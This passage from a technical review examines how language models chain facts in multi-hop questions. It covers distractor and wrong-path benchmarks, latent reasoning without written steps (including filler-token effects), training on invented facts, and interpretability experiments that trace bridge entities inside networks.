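Linking the paragraphs into a path has only a modest effect, however. For Mixtral and Llama-2-70B, unlinked paragraphs lowered performance about 80% as much as linked ones, so most of the drop came from paragraphs that individually resembled the gold ones.

GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with the unlinked paragraphs, and two very different explanations could account for why links didn't hurt its performance. It may have matched paragraphs to the question one at a time, or it may have worked strictly in order. The prompt told the models to write out the sub-questions and answer each in turn, so if GPT-3.5 chose *Road Blaster* at the first step, it had already gone wrong, whether or not the text mentioned a remake. Links would matter only if the model went back after reaching a dead end.

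Results on the sets that imitated only the second hop suggest that GPT-3.5 took the hops in order. These sets contain the most rival answers, so they should be hardest for a model that looks for the answer without first finding the bridge entity. They were the hardest for Longformer, the model trained on HotpotQA, but by far the easiest for GPT-3.5, which suggests that GPT-3.5 usually went wrong while looking for the bridge entity. The sets used somewhat different questions, so a gap of a point or two means little, but GPT-3.5's drop in score varied by 9 points between them.

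Bhuiya and colleagues take Longformer's pattern as a sign that fine-tuned models rely on simpler word matching than prompted ones. That seems right, although Longformer still scored highest of the five with the invented paragraphs in place, so a model can use cruder cues and get more answers right.

Ambiguous questions like the one about the hockey arena can't account for much of the drop in scores. Such ambiguity is more likely when the changed detail is an ordinary word rather than a name, but GPT-3.5 lost about as much on those items (24.6 points) as on items with changed names (23.3 points). Among the prompted models in the table, only Llama-2-13B showed a significant difference between the two kinds of item, and it did worse on names.

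Changing the prompting method made little difference. On the ordinary-word items with one wrong path, Llama-2-13B lost 19.4 points with the original method, 16.2 when its most common answer over several attempts was used, and 17.3 with more explicit instructions. Those instructions increased Llama-2-70B's loss from about 15 points to nearly 20.

### One wrong path or two

Under the guessing formula from the discussion of edge cases, a model joins the facts on a share *r* of the questions and otherwise picks at random among the paths that roughly fit. With one wrong path, GPT-3.5's F1 fell from 76.6 to 56.0, so it kept 73% of its score. That gives r = 2 × 0.73 − 1 = 0.46, and a predicted share of 0.46 + 0.54/3 = 64% for two wrong paths. The actual share was 55%, as F1 fell from 78.5 to 43.1.

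| Share of original F1 kept | One wrong path | Two, by the formula | Two, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 77% | 69% | 64% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74% | 65% | 63% |
| Llama-2-70B | 82% | 75% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73% | 64% | 55% |
| Longformer | 82% | 75% | 60% |

This calculation is rough, like the one for GPT-4, because F1 is not a probability and the two columns of scores come from different questions. But the errors are all in the same direction.

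Unreliable checking could also explain the fall, just as well as interference could. A system with an *r* of zero might be 2.7 times as likely to pick the true path as any given wrong one. It would then be right on 73% of questions with one wrong path and 58% with two, which is closer to GPT-3.5's scores than the formula's predictions are. If GPT-3.5 worked this way, it would be misleading to say that it reasoned on 46% of the questions and guessed on the rest.

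### Invented facts

Researchers have to replace the true facts too, so that a model can't answer by remembering that Adam Dawes made the remake, but this has its own drawback.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured that drop in *CofCA* without adding wrong paths. They had a language model replace the names and other key words in 300 Wikipedia passages, then translated the results into Chinese and back to change the sentences too. Each passage got new two-, three- and four-hop questions, with their sub-questions. GPT-4 scored 69.9 EM on a sample of HotpotQA and 53.1 on the new two-hop questions. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 72.2 and 59.4.

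Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to memorised facts, but the two sets contain different questions, and the new ones may be harder or less well written. GPT-4 judged a sample of the new questions and found that 6% to 8% couldn't be answered from the passage.

A smaller experiment in the same paper gives a better estimate. The researchers altered another 300 passages, this time from HotpotQA, and tested the models at each stage. GPT-4 scored 71.4 on the original passages, 65.6 after key words were replaced and 63.5 after the translation. It lost about 8 points in all, roughly half the 17-point gap in the main comparison, and about 2 of those points came from the rewording in translation.

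Wu and colleagues also asked the models the sub-questions of each two-hop question, much as Tang and colleagues had done with HotpotQA.

| Share of two-hop questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full question and both parts right | 13.3% | 36.3% | 45.2% |
| Full question right, a part wrong | 17.7% | 8.0% | 8.9% |
| Full question wrong, both parts right | 9.3% | 12.3% | 9.8% |
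| Right answers that came with a failed part | 57% | 18% | 16% |

They conclude that models "usually bypass the correct reasoning chain". That could describe GPT-3.5, but it doesn't fit the two stronger models. Both are below 19%, the rate that unrelated errors on one in ten sub-questions would produce, as in the calculation for Llama-2. They also could not have recalled the answers, because the facts were invented. The table is therefore modest evidence that these models mostly worked through the two facts when there was no planned wrong path.

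### A wrong path at every hop

CRiT-QA, a test by Yun and colleagues, combines invented facts with wrong paths. To invent the facts, a language model writes out the chain of facts behind a MuSiQue question as a series of statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and then changes every object.

Then it adds one wrong path for each hop, and each path leaves the true chain at a different point. For the question about the county of Mark Dismore's birthplace, one wrong path might go to the town where Dismore went to school and then to that town's county. Another might go to the right birthplace and then to a county that merely borders it. These two paths need three invented paragraphs, one for each false step. In a simple chain of *N* hops, the path that leaves at the first hop has *N* false steps, the next has *N* − 1, and so on, which makes up to

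N + (N − 1) + … + 1 = N(N + 1)/2

invented paragraphs. That is 3 for two hops, 6 for three and 10 for four.

The invented facts lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's EM score by 8.2 points, and adding the wrong paths lowered it by another 3.1. The second drop is remarkably small given that, before the wrong paths were added, the model had read only the gold paragraphs, with no distractors.

It is also probably an underestimate. The comparison of the separate steps gives Gemini 47.7 EM on the finished test, but the paper's main results give it 44.3. Its scores by length are 44.9 for two hops, 45.1 for three and 40.7 for four, so its average cannot be 47.7. If 44.3 is the correct score, the wrong paths lowered its score by 6.6 points, a little under half of the total loss. The paper's figures for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, are consistent. That model lost 10.2 points to the invented facts and 5.5 to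 the wrong paths.

Longer questions come with more invented paragraphs, but Gemini's scores don't suggest a simple effect of either length or distraction. Gemini did as well on three-hop questions with up to six invented paragraphs as on two-hop questions with three, and did worse only at four hops. A tester could separate the effects of length and distraction by making the questions longer while keeping the number of wrong paths constant.

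Yun and colleagues do not report human scores or a manual check of the questions. This matters because the wrong paths lowered Gemini's scores so little. Bhuiya and colleagues discarded about one in ten of their ordinary-word items as contradictory. If one in ten CRiT-QA questions had a similar fault, those questions alone could account for a loss of 3 to 7 points.

The loss may also be small because the wrong paths are too easy to reject. The instructions for CRiT-QA require a relation that is clearly different in meaning from the true one. Tao and colleagues, who also combined invented facts with wrong paths, wanted similar relations. In their example, the question is about a manuscript by Evan Hale's son, which is on display at one museum. The wrong path leads to a manuscript by Hale's nephew at another museum, so the reader has to remember the word "son" to tell which museum is correct.

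One study compared two kinds of wrong path on 73 questions. A strict path differs from the true chain in one relation, at the hop it targets, and otherwise keeps the chain's structure. A flexible path may diverge from the chain later. Six older models, including GPT-4o, averaged 58.8% with the rewritten gold facts and no wrong paths. Flexible paths reduced this to 34.2%, strict paths to 25.3%, and both together to 19.5%. The three models from 2026 lost far less, falling from 93.0% to 87.9% with strict paths. Strict paths did more harm than flexible ones in both groups, as one would expect if models check details but not thoroughly. The strict and flexible sets may also have differed in how many paths they contained.

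A manual review removed seven of the original 80 questions in the sample because the question or its reference answer was ambiguous, incomplete or invalid.

### The first few distractors

Once a text contains some misleading passages, their number matters less than one might expect. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) kept text length constant and varied only the misleading share. For the misleading passages, or hard distractors, they used a search program to pick Wikipedia passages similar to the question and another model to remove any that contained the answer. The rest was harmless filler, a few repeated sentences such as "The grass is green".

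Llama-3.1-8B answered 70.0% of HotpotQA questions correctly in a text of 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) with only filler around the gold text. Its accuracy fell to 60.0% with 1% hard distractors (about ten passages) and to 47.5% with 10%. It fell no further with 100% hard distractors, where it was 48.0%.

Gao and colleagues explain this by the way a transformer distributes its *attention*, the set of weights that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The weights always add up to one, so whatever goes to a distractor is lost to the gold passage. In the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that retrieve information, a token in a hard distractor received roughly 340 times the weight of a token of filler. If *p* is the hard share of the distractors, the weight left for the gold passage in a long text is approximately proportional to

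1 / ((1 − p) + 340p).

This weight is 1 when there are no hard distractors, 0.23 when they make up 1% of the text, and 0.03 at 10%, so adding more can lower it only slightly.

The formula explains the shape of the curve better than the size of the drop. It estimates that the gold passage loses 97% of its weight at a hard share of 10%, yet Llama-3.1-8B still answered nearly half of the questions correctly. The steepness also depends on the filler. When random Wikipedia passages replaced the repeated sentences, the score was 49.0% with no hard distractors, 43.5% at 10% and 48.0% at 100%. Ordinary text had already caused most of the drop, and adding hard distractors did not clearly lower the score further.

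A shorter text is closer to HotpotQA's ten paragraphs. At 4,000 tokens with the repeated filler, Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.5% with no hard distractors, 77.5% when about three passages were hard, and 67.0% when all of them were. Nearly half of the drop came from the first tenth of the distractors, so the pattern is still there but much weaker. A single hard passage lowered the score by 1.5 points, or three questions out of 200, which could be chance. One wrong path lowered the scores of the prompted models in Bhuiya and colleagues' study by between 7 and 21 points. The models and prompts were different, but the contrast suggests that a passage on a related topic distracts a model far less than one that imitates the question in all but a detail.

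Users' documents are still likely to contain those retrieved passages, which can seriously harm performance when there are many of them. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) report that leading models lost up to 80% of their performance on a mix of tasks when the prompt included irrelevant or misleading material.

With wrong paths, too, the first usually did more damage than the second. GPT-3.5 lost 27% of its score when one wrong path was added and a further 18% when a second was added. The second loss is still large, and these figures don't suggest that the harm had begun to level off at two wrong paths.

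## Tests of chaining remembered facts without written steps

In a closed-book test, a model can't find the answer by matching words in a paragraph or be misled by a planted one, so the results are a separate kind of evidence. But these tests allow other shortcuts. Suppose a model must name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended route goes from Johansson to 1984, then from 1984 to the United States. But Johansson is American, and many web pages mention both her and the United States, so a model that has picked up this association can answer correctly without the year. It could also give that answer because the United States is a common answer to questions about countries.

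Most of these studies also forbid a chain of thought. Once a model has written the intermediate year, "1984", only a single-hop question remains. If it has to answer immediately, it must find and use the year inside the network, which is called latent reasoning. The results also matter in practice, because developers who hope to supervise models by reading their written steps need to know how much a model can do without writing any.

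### Counting only the facts a model knows

A wrong answer to a two-hop question may mean only that the model doesn't know one of the facts. Press and colleagues (2023) therefore took the questions for which a model could supply each fact separately and measured the compositionality gap, the share it still got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) measures *latent composability*, the share of such questions that a model gets right without writing the bridge entity, after removing those it could have guessed.

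Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 two-hop questions, and the model knows both single facts for 400 of them. If it answers 100 of those 400 correctly, its composability is 25% before any correction for guessing, and its compositionality gap is 75%. The tester then removes the name from each question, so that it asks only about "the year the person was born", and the model still answers 60 of the 100 correctly. Dropping those 60 leaves 340 questions, 40 of them answered correctly, and composability falls to about 12%.

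Although this correction removes only right answers, it does not understate how often the model joins the facts, provided that whether the model can guess an answer is independent of whether it can join the facts. Suppose the model joins the facts on a share *c* of the questions and can guess the answer to a share *g*. It is then right on c + (1 − c)g of the questions. Dropping the guessable ones leaves c(1 − g) right answers out of 1 − g, a ratio of exactly *c*.

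### Questions whose ends never meet

To remove the other shortcut, Yang and colleagues built SOCRATES, a dataset in which the first entity and the answer should never have appeared together in training. They searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for pairs of facts that are each well known but that people rarely combine in writing. They left out cases like the Johansson question, where a more direct fact (her country of birth) gives the same answer. They also left out names that reveal the bridge entity, such as the University of Washington.

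That produced about 100,000 questions. Developers rarely publish their training data, so Yang and colleagues used six public collections with 4.8 billion documents as a substitute. They deleted a question if any name for its first entity appeared in the same document as any name for its answer, which left 7,232 questions. They then asked 41 models to fill in a blank without showing any steps, and excluded answers in which a model wrote out the bridge entity anyway.

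| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Latent composability, all questions | 7.6% | 8.4% |
| Bridge entity is a country | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| Bridge entity is a year | 5.7% | 6.7% |

A typical country question asks for the national anthem of the country where a certain university is located, and a typical year question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born.

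The overall figures are low mainly because of the mix of questions. Nearly all pairs of a person and a national anthem had appeared together somewhere, so the filter removed most of the country questions. Of the questions that remained, 6,975 have a year as the bridge entity and only 166 have a country. If the two kinds had counted equally, GPT-4o would have scored about 45%. So 7.6% isn't a good summary of how well GPT-4o joins remembered facts. Neither is 84.5%, because it comes from at most 166 questions, most of them about universities, whose names can hint at a country even when they don't state it.

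Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well with countries because their training text often presents facts about a country together or already combined. Writers mention the anthem of an athlete's home country but rarely the Nobel laureate of an athlete's birth year.

To see how much the precautions mattered, they built a second dataset with almost the same mix of question types but without the filters. Average composability across a set of models was about three times as high on this dataset. They also checked *Compositional Celebrities*, the questions Press and colleagues had used, against one public training collection. The person and the answer appeared together in at least one document for 85% of the questions, and for all of those about the capital of a celebrity's country.

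When GPT-4o could write out its steps, its composability on SOCRATES rose from 7.6% to 92.8%, and it was similarly high for every type of bridge entity. This result is usually cited to show how weak latent reasoning is, but it also bears on whether models chain facts at all, because the filters apply to these answers too. If an obscure person and a laureate never appeared together, a model that names the right laureate for the person's birth year can't have done so by associating the two. GPT-4o therefore does join remembered facts when it can write out its steps, though in these tests it mostly failed to join them when it couldn't.

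The remaining weakness of SOCRATES is that its 4.8 billion public documents are only a substitute for a commercial model's real training data. Yang and colleagues repeated the check with Google Search, and composability remained high for certain question types. They also ran a strict version on OLMo 7B, a small open model whose developers had published its training text in order. At some point in its training, OLMo could recall both facts for 110 questions that it didn't seem able to answer by guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at least once, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the single facts first. The first entity and the answer had never appeared in the same stretch of its training text, which rules out the shortcut by association, although 13 questions is a small sample.

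### Chains of numbers

A newer dataset, from Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, avoids associations by making the bridge entity a number. One example asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon, but nobody has reason to write about Tesla and radon together. The questions draw on ages at death, atomic numbers, seats in state legislatures, prize winners by year and the order in which American states joined the union. A three-hop question might go from an element to its atomic number, from that number to a state, and from the state to its motto.

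Each question template has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score below 5%. Greenblatt also avoided steps that a model may not need to look up separately. For example, the phrase "17th US president" is so common that a model may treat it as another name for Andrew Johnson, and a question containing it would then have one hop fewer than it appears to.

| Right answers without written steps | Two hops | Three hops |
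|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

"Filler" means the numbers 1 to 300 followed the question. For GPT-4, the table shows its best score across several conditions.

These accuracies include questions where the model didn't know one of the facts. If Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model of late 2025, knew each fact 95% of the time, it would know both for about 90% of the two-hop questions, and 60% accuracy would mean a composability of about 67%. The questions don't seem to be much easier than those in SOCRATES, since GPT-4 scored about as badly here as GPT-4o did there. Most of the difference between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro is therefore probably a real improvement.

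Gemini's scores for two and three hops fit a constant probability of success per join. A two-hop question needs one join, and each further hop adds another. If Gemini makes each join with a probability of 0.60, it should get 0.60² = 36% of the three-hop questions right, and it got 34%. Without filler, the same calculation predicts 21%, and the measured score was 18%. For four hops, it predicts 0.60³ = 22% with filler. But every model that Greenblatt tested was at or near chance on four hops, so something other than a constant risk of error per join must have stopped them. They may have run out of layers, since a model has to complete each lookup within a fixed number of them.

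In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would still struggle to combine facts without written steps, and he opened two public forecasting questions to test this. The easier question asked whether a model could add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death by 2026. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each did so in 128 out of 128 attempts. The harder question asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 never got it right.

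Both questions had been public for years, so they might have been in a model's training data, but a memorized answer wouldn't explain why filler helped so much. Greenblatt also wrote similar, unpublished questions. Gemini scored 36% with filler on the harder kind, so its result on the famous question overstates its ability.

### What filler adds

The numbers from 1 to 300 contain no information about Tesla or radon. But a transformer runs its layers once for every token, so 300 extra tokens give it 300 more positions where it can do part of the computation. The extra tokens don't add layers, so the longest possible sequence of operations stays the same. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as adding filler.

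Filler doesn't change the model's weights or provide facts, so every additional right answer shows that the model already had what it needed. Without filler, Gemini failed on 54% of the two-hop questions. Filler reduced that by 14 points, or about a quarter. In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, at least that quarter of the failures were performance failures, caused by a limit on computation at answer time. The other failures could have the same cause, since nothing suggests that 300 numbers are the best possible aid.

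Users can't turn off Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply, sent it through a service called OpenRouter, and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back. Greenblatt sees a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned in writing and OpenRouter didn't pass the reasoning on, which would make the scores much too high. The unusual set-up could also have lowered the scores.

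The four-hop results are evidence against much hidden writing. A model that could write out its steps should manage four hops nearly as well as two. If Gemini had done this on, say, 20% of the questions, it would have got most of those right at four hops too, instead of scoring near chance. The effect of filler on Gemini is less clear. Greenblatt reports that Gemini returned reasoning much more often under some combinations of filler and repeats than under others, and those answers counted as wrong. Part of the rise from 46% to 60% could therefore come from a change in how often Gemini returned reasoning. This doesn't apply to Claude Opus 4, whose two-hop score nearly doubled with filler.

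Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found the same effect in open models in *Reading Between the Dots*. They asked questions such as what the last letter is in the name of the capital of Haryana, a state in India. Adding dots or numbers after the question raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70% and Kimi K2's from 69% to 75%. Neither model had special training in step-by-step reasoning. Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet worked about equally well on a simpler task that required adding a number to one remembered fact, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question didn't help, presumably because the model had nothing to work on yet.

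Not every model benefits. Brauer and colleagues found only a small gain on the letter questions for the large model Qwen 3 480B, and none on addition. Greenblatt's earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, reports that models from before 2024 gained nothing from filler, whereas Opus 4.5 rose from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition mathematics. Models seem to have learned only recently to use the extra computation that filler allows. If filler doesn't help an older model, computation may still be the limit.

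### Following links in the prompt

Latent reasoning requires recalling facts and joining them. A tester can isolate the joining by putting the facts in the prompt while still forbidding written steps. Greenblatt did this with Opus 4.5 by giving it a table of every possible value for each hop. When the question and tables were repeated, it answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. Opus 4.5 had done worse than Opus 4 when both had to recall the facts from memory.

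The limits that Greenblatt measured don't apply to all language models, since models from late 2026 have gone much further. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports a lookup task of up to ten hops, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly without writing any reasoning. GPT-5.5 got 63%. Filler still raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 points, so even this model doesn't perform at its best when it answers immediately.

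Following links in a table is easier than recalling facts, because a model can match identical strings at each hop. The contrast still suggests that Opus 4.5 had less trouble with chaining itself than with recalling a second fact just after working out internally which fact it needed.

Small models can fail to combine two facts even when both are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of up to 8 billion parameters from scratch and gave them a few short sentences with three birth years and three links, such as "Ann was born in 1987" and "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The models had to complete a sentence about Bob's year of birth. Guessing among the three years would score 33%. The largest transformers reached about 50%, and adding 500 unrelated tokens removed most of their gain over guessing. Allen-Zhu thinks larger models may well learn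 the skill and recommends showing models simple two-hop examples early in training.

### Invented facts that don't combine

Testers can never be quite sure what a model has read about natural facts, but they can remove that doubt by teaching it invented ones. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, made up 693 trios of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 30 paraphrases of each fact. For 450 of the trios, the training also included the two-hop question (where Russ's spouse was born), answered both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn the task. They then tested the models on two-hop questions about the other 243.

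All four models learned the single facts and could mostly combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they scored at chance. Balesni and colleagues also checked the probability two of the models gave the right city, and it was no higher than if the answers had been shuffled among the questions.

The order in which the facts were stored doesn't seem to explain the failure. If the fact about Hay's birthplace sits in an earlier layer than the fact about Russ's marriage, the network has already passed the birthplace by the time it finds Hay. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and the models should have answered about half of the questions. Balesni and colleagues also forced the first facts into the lower layers and the second into the middle ones, but this didn't help.

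They did get latent answers under three other conditions:

- Both facts were in the same training document.
- Both facts were in the prompt.
- One fact was invented and the other was natural.

The result for shared documents is weak evidence of reasoning because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, a model can learn to associate Russ and Showing directly if they always appear in the same document. SOCRATES was built to exclude this shortcut.

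The mixed condition, which pairs an invented fact with a natural one, is more convincing. Llama 3 8B learned, for example, that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to name the creator of that person's favourite language. It can't have seen the invented person mentioned with Scala's real creator, Martin Odersky. On average it answered about 20% of such questions correctly, but it knew only about 65% of the natural facts when asked separately. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a composability of roughly 31%. Balesni and colleagues call this definitive evidence that language models can do latent two-hop reasoning, but the result surprised them and they couldn't say why one natural fact made such a difference.

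### Which facts a model can use second

In a later study, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The training data included every fact on its own, along with many two-hop examples built from only 95% of the facts, which can be called the practised facts. The other 5% never appeared in a two-hop example. Either fact in a two-hop test question can therefore be practised or unpractised, which gives four kinds of question.

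| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance | 97% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance | 84% |

An ordinary model could use a fact it had seen only on its own for the first hop, but not for the second. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what the layers learn. When a model trains on "Hay was born in Showing", its lower layers learn to find the city from the name "Hay", and its upper layers only have to pass the city on to the output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find Hay, so the upper layers would have to look up the city, which they have never learned to do for this fact. Balesni and colleagues had similarly suggested that a model learns Hay separately as a word to produce and as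 a word to read, and that the two may not have the same form inside the network. Writing the name down solves the problem because the model can then read it.

The looped transformer in the table uses the same layers twice, so the second hop can also use what the lower layers have learned, and most of the failures disappear. The looped models were less reliable on natural-language questions made from Wikidata, scoring 62% to 66% when both facts were unpractised.

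This pattern fits the results of Balesni and colleagues well. With fully invented trios, the models failed when tested on second facts they had never practised using in a two-hop question. In the mixed condition, the second fact was natural. A model has probably read about the creator of Scala in many settings, including sentences that refer to Scala indirectly, through something else. The same reasoning would explain why GPT-4o could name the anthem of a university's country but not the laureate of someone's birth year. This explanation is a conjecture, since nobody knows how often real training text uses such facts as the second step. If it is correct, the models should fail again when the first fact is natural and the second is invented.

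In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found the same failure in ordinary English. They trained versions of GPT-2 on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models answered 97% of the single-fact questions correctly but almost none of the two-hop questions, such as those asking for the birthday of someone's friend. The researchers then added two-hop statements about some of the people to the training text. For those people, accuracy on two-hop questions left out of the later fine-tuning rose to as much as 76%. For everyone else it stayed at 1% to 2%, whatever the form of the added statements.

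The models may have reached 76% with little reasoning. The added statements were about the same people as the test questions, and Karmim and colleagues think the models learned associations for particular people rather than a general way of combining facts. Even for the people in the added statements, three-hop accuracy was about 1%. The statements helped only if they left the friend unnamed, as the test questions do; those that named the friend didn't help on their own.

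Karmim and colleagues' conclusion that a model can combine facts about someone only if that person appeared in a two-hop context during training seems too strong. Zhang and colleagues avoided this requirement by looping the model's layers, and Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, did so with an ordinary small transformer. They showed it each individual fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder in front, so that the fact stood where the second hop stands in a two-hop question. The model learned to combine all the held-out facts, though it never saw them in a two-hop example. This worked only if the model also saw the facts from its two-hop training examples in the new format, presumably because nothing else connected that format with the two-hop questions it had learned to answer.

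All of these experiments used models far smaller than Gemini 3 Pro, and most used artificial data, so we can't assume their scores of zero apply to current systems. A strict rule about exposure doesn't easily explain Gemini's results on Greenblatt's questions. Ordinary text rarely leads from an element's atomic number to the winner of a prize, yet Gemini got most of the two-hop questions right. Its training data may have included enough varied text to make many facts usable as the second hop, or Google may have trained it on similar puzzles. Outsiders can't tell which without access to that data.

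## Evidence from inside the network

A model gets the same score for a correct answer to a closed-book question whether it went through the bridge entity or had stored the answer as a single association. Researchers with access to the network's internal activity can investigate which occurred by looking for a trace of the bridge entity in the intermediate layers, then testing whether the answer depends on that trace.

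### Reading a layer and changing it

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token of the text, and every layer adds to those numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final token into a score for every possible next token. The *logit lens*, a common way to read an intermediate layer, applies the same conversion to that layer's list. If a model is processing "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and "Stevie" gets a high score halfway through the layers, the model has probably identified the singer as Stevie Wonder.

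But the model may represent Stevie Wonder without using that representation to find his mother's name. The song's title could activate the singer's name simply because the two often occur together, while the mother's name comes from a stored link with the song. To rule this out, researchers change the numbers inside the network and see whether the answer changes. If they replace the representation of Stevie Wonder with one of Michael Jackson and the model names Jackson's mother, the representation of the singer must be able to affect the answer, because they changed nothing else.

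Classifiers and interventions can both mislead. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, trained simple classifiers to recover answers from the layers of three models. They warn that when a classifier does no better than a baseline, the layer may still contain the information in a form the classifier can't detect. An intervention that pushes a model strongly enough towards a particular word can make it produce that word whatever it was computing before. A convincing intervention therefore changes the intermediate step and leaves the model to work out the new answer.

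### Testing each hop

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested the two hops separately in three sizes of Llama-2. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer".

For the first hop, they replaced "the singer of 'Thriller'" with "the singer of 'Superstition'" and checked whether the score for "Stevie" rose inside the network. By chance it would rise half the time. In the best layer it rose in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest. They also kept the song and changed the relation, from "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'" to "the singer of 'Superstition'". This test is stricter because the title is in both prompts and can't explain a difference by itself. The corresponding figures were 63% and 76%.

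For the second hop, they calculated the effect of nudging the network's internal state towards Stevie Wonder. If the model uses the singer's identity to find his mother, its predictions should move closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The calculated change was in this direction in 61% to 65% of cases, again with 50% expected by chance, and the largest model did no better than the smaller ones.

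Both tests succeeded on the same prompt about 40% of the time. This is above the 25% expected by chance, but it is roughly the rate expected if the two successes were unrelated. For the smallest model, the separate success rates of 71% and 64% multiply to 45%, and the measured joint rate was 46%. With the changed relation, the product is 40% and the measured rate was 38%. The comparison is rough because each percentage comes from its own best layer, but the joint result adds little evidence of a connected process beyond the separate results.

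Results varied widely by type of question. Questions about the national anthem of the country led by a given president were among the strongest, and both tests succeeded in 66% to 82% of cases in every model and version. The bridge entity in these questions is a country, as it was in the SOCRATES questions that GPT-4o answered best. Up to 12 of the 52 types passed the threshold for strong evidence. The paper's abstract describes these types as using the pathway in "more than 80% of the prompts", but the threshold for both hops together was 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

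The study can't show whether the bridge entity determined any particular answer, because it used tiny nudges and measured only the direction of their effect. Yang and colleagues say that the pathway they looked for may not be the main one that produces the model's output.

### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) intervened much more directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

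They first trained a more readable network to imitate part of Haiku. Its units, called *features*, often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Texas or state capitals. They traced which features contributed to which and drew the result as a diagram, called an *attribution graph*. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku, which they tested by intervening in Haiku itself.

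When they suppressed the Dallas features, activity in the Texas features fell and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for "capital", the Texas features hardly changed. Then they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, identified the features for California, and substituted them for the Texas features in the original run. Haiku then answered "Sacramento".

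The prompt still said Dallas, so a stored link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced Sacramento. The network must have a mechanism that finds a state's capital even when the text never names the state. This is good evidence that Haiku can do the second hop as a separate step. How much the original answer depended on that step is less certain, because Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut operating alongside it.

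*ADAG* (2026) reports a similar experiment that disturbed the intermediate step in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Steering a group of components labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Steering a less relevant group, labelled "western state capitals", left "Austin" at 96.5%. The Texas components clearly mattered, but "Austin" was still the most likely answer. Either the model had another route to it, or the group didn't include everything that represented Texas.

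Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from the cases that worked, and say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The result for Dallas-type questions has since held up on a larger sample, though in a different model. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, wrote 100 such questions, half with an American state as the bridge entity and half with a country. Their automated method found the bridge entity inside Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, for 97 of them. The right answer became less likely when they suppressed the bridge entity and more likely when they amplified it, including on questions the model had got wrong. So Gemma sometimes found the state or country and still failed to give its capital.

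Changing a model's internal representation of a country can also affect more than one later step. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes a model that was shown the Canadian flag and asked which administrative division contains the country's capital. Intervening on the components for the country changed its answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". But the model wrote the capital first, so it may have found Attica from the word "Athens" in its own answer.

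### Answers without a visible middle step

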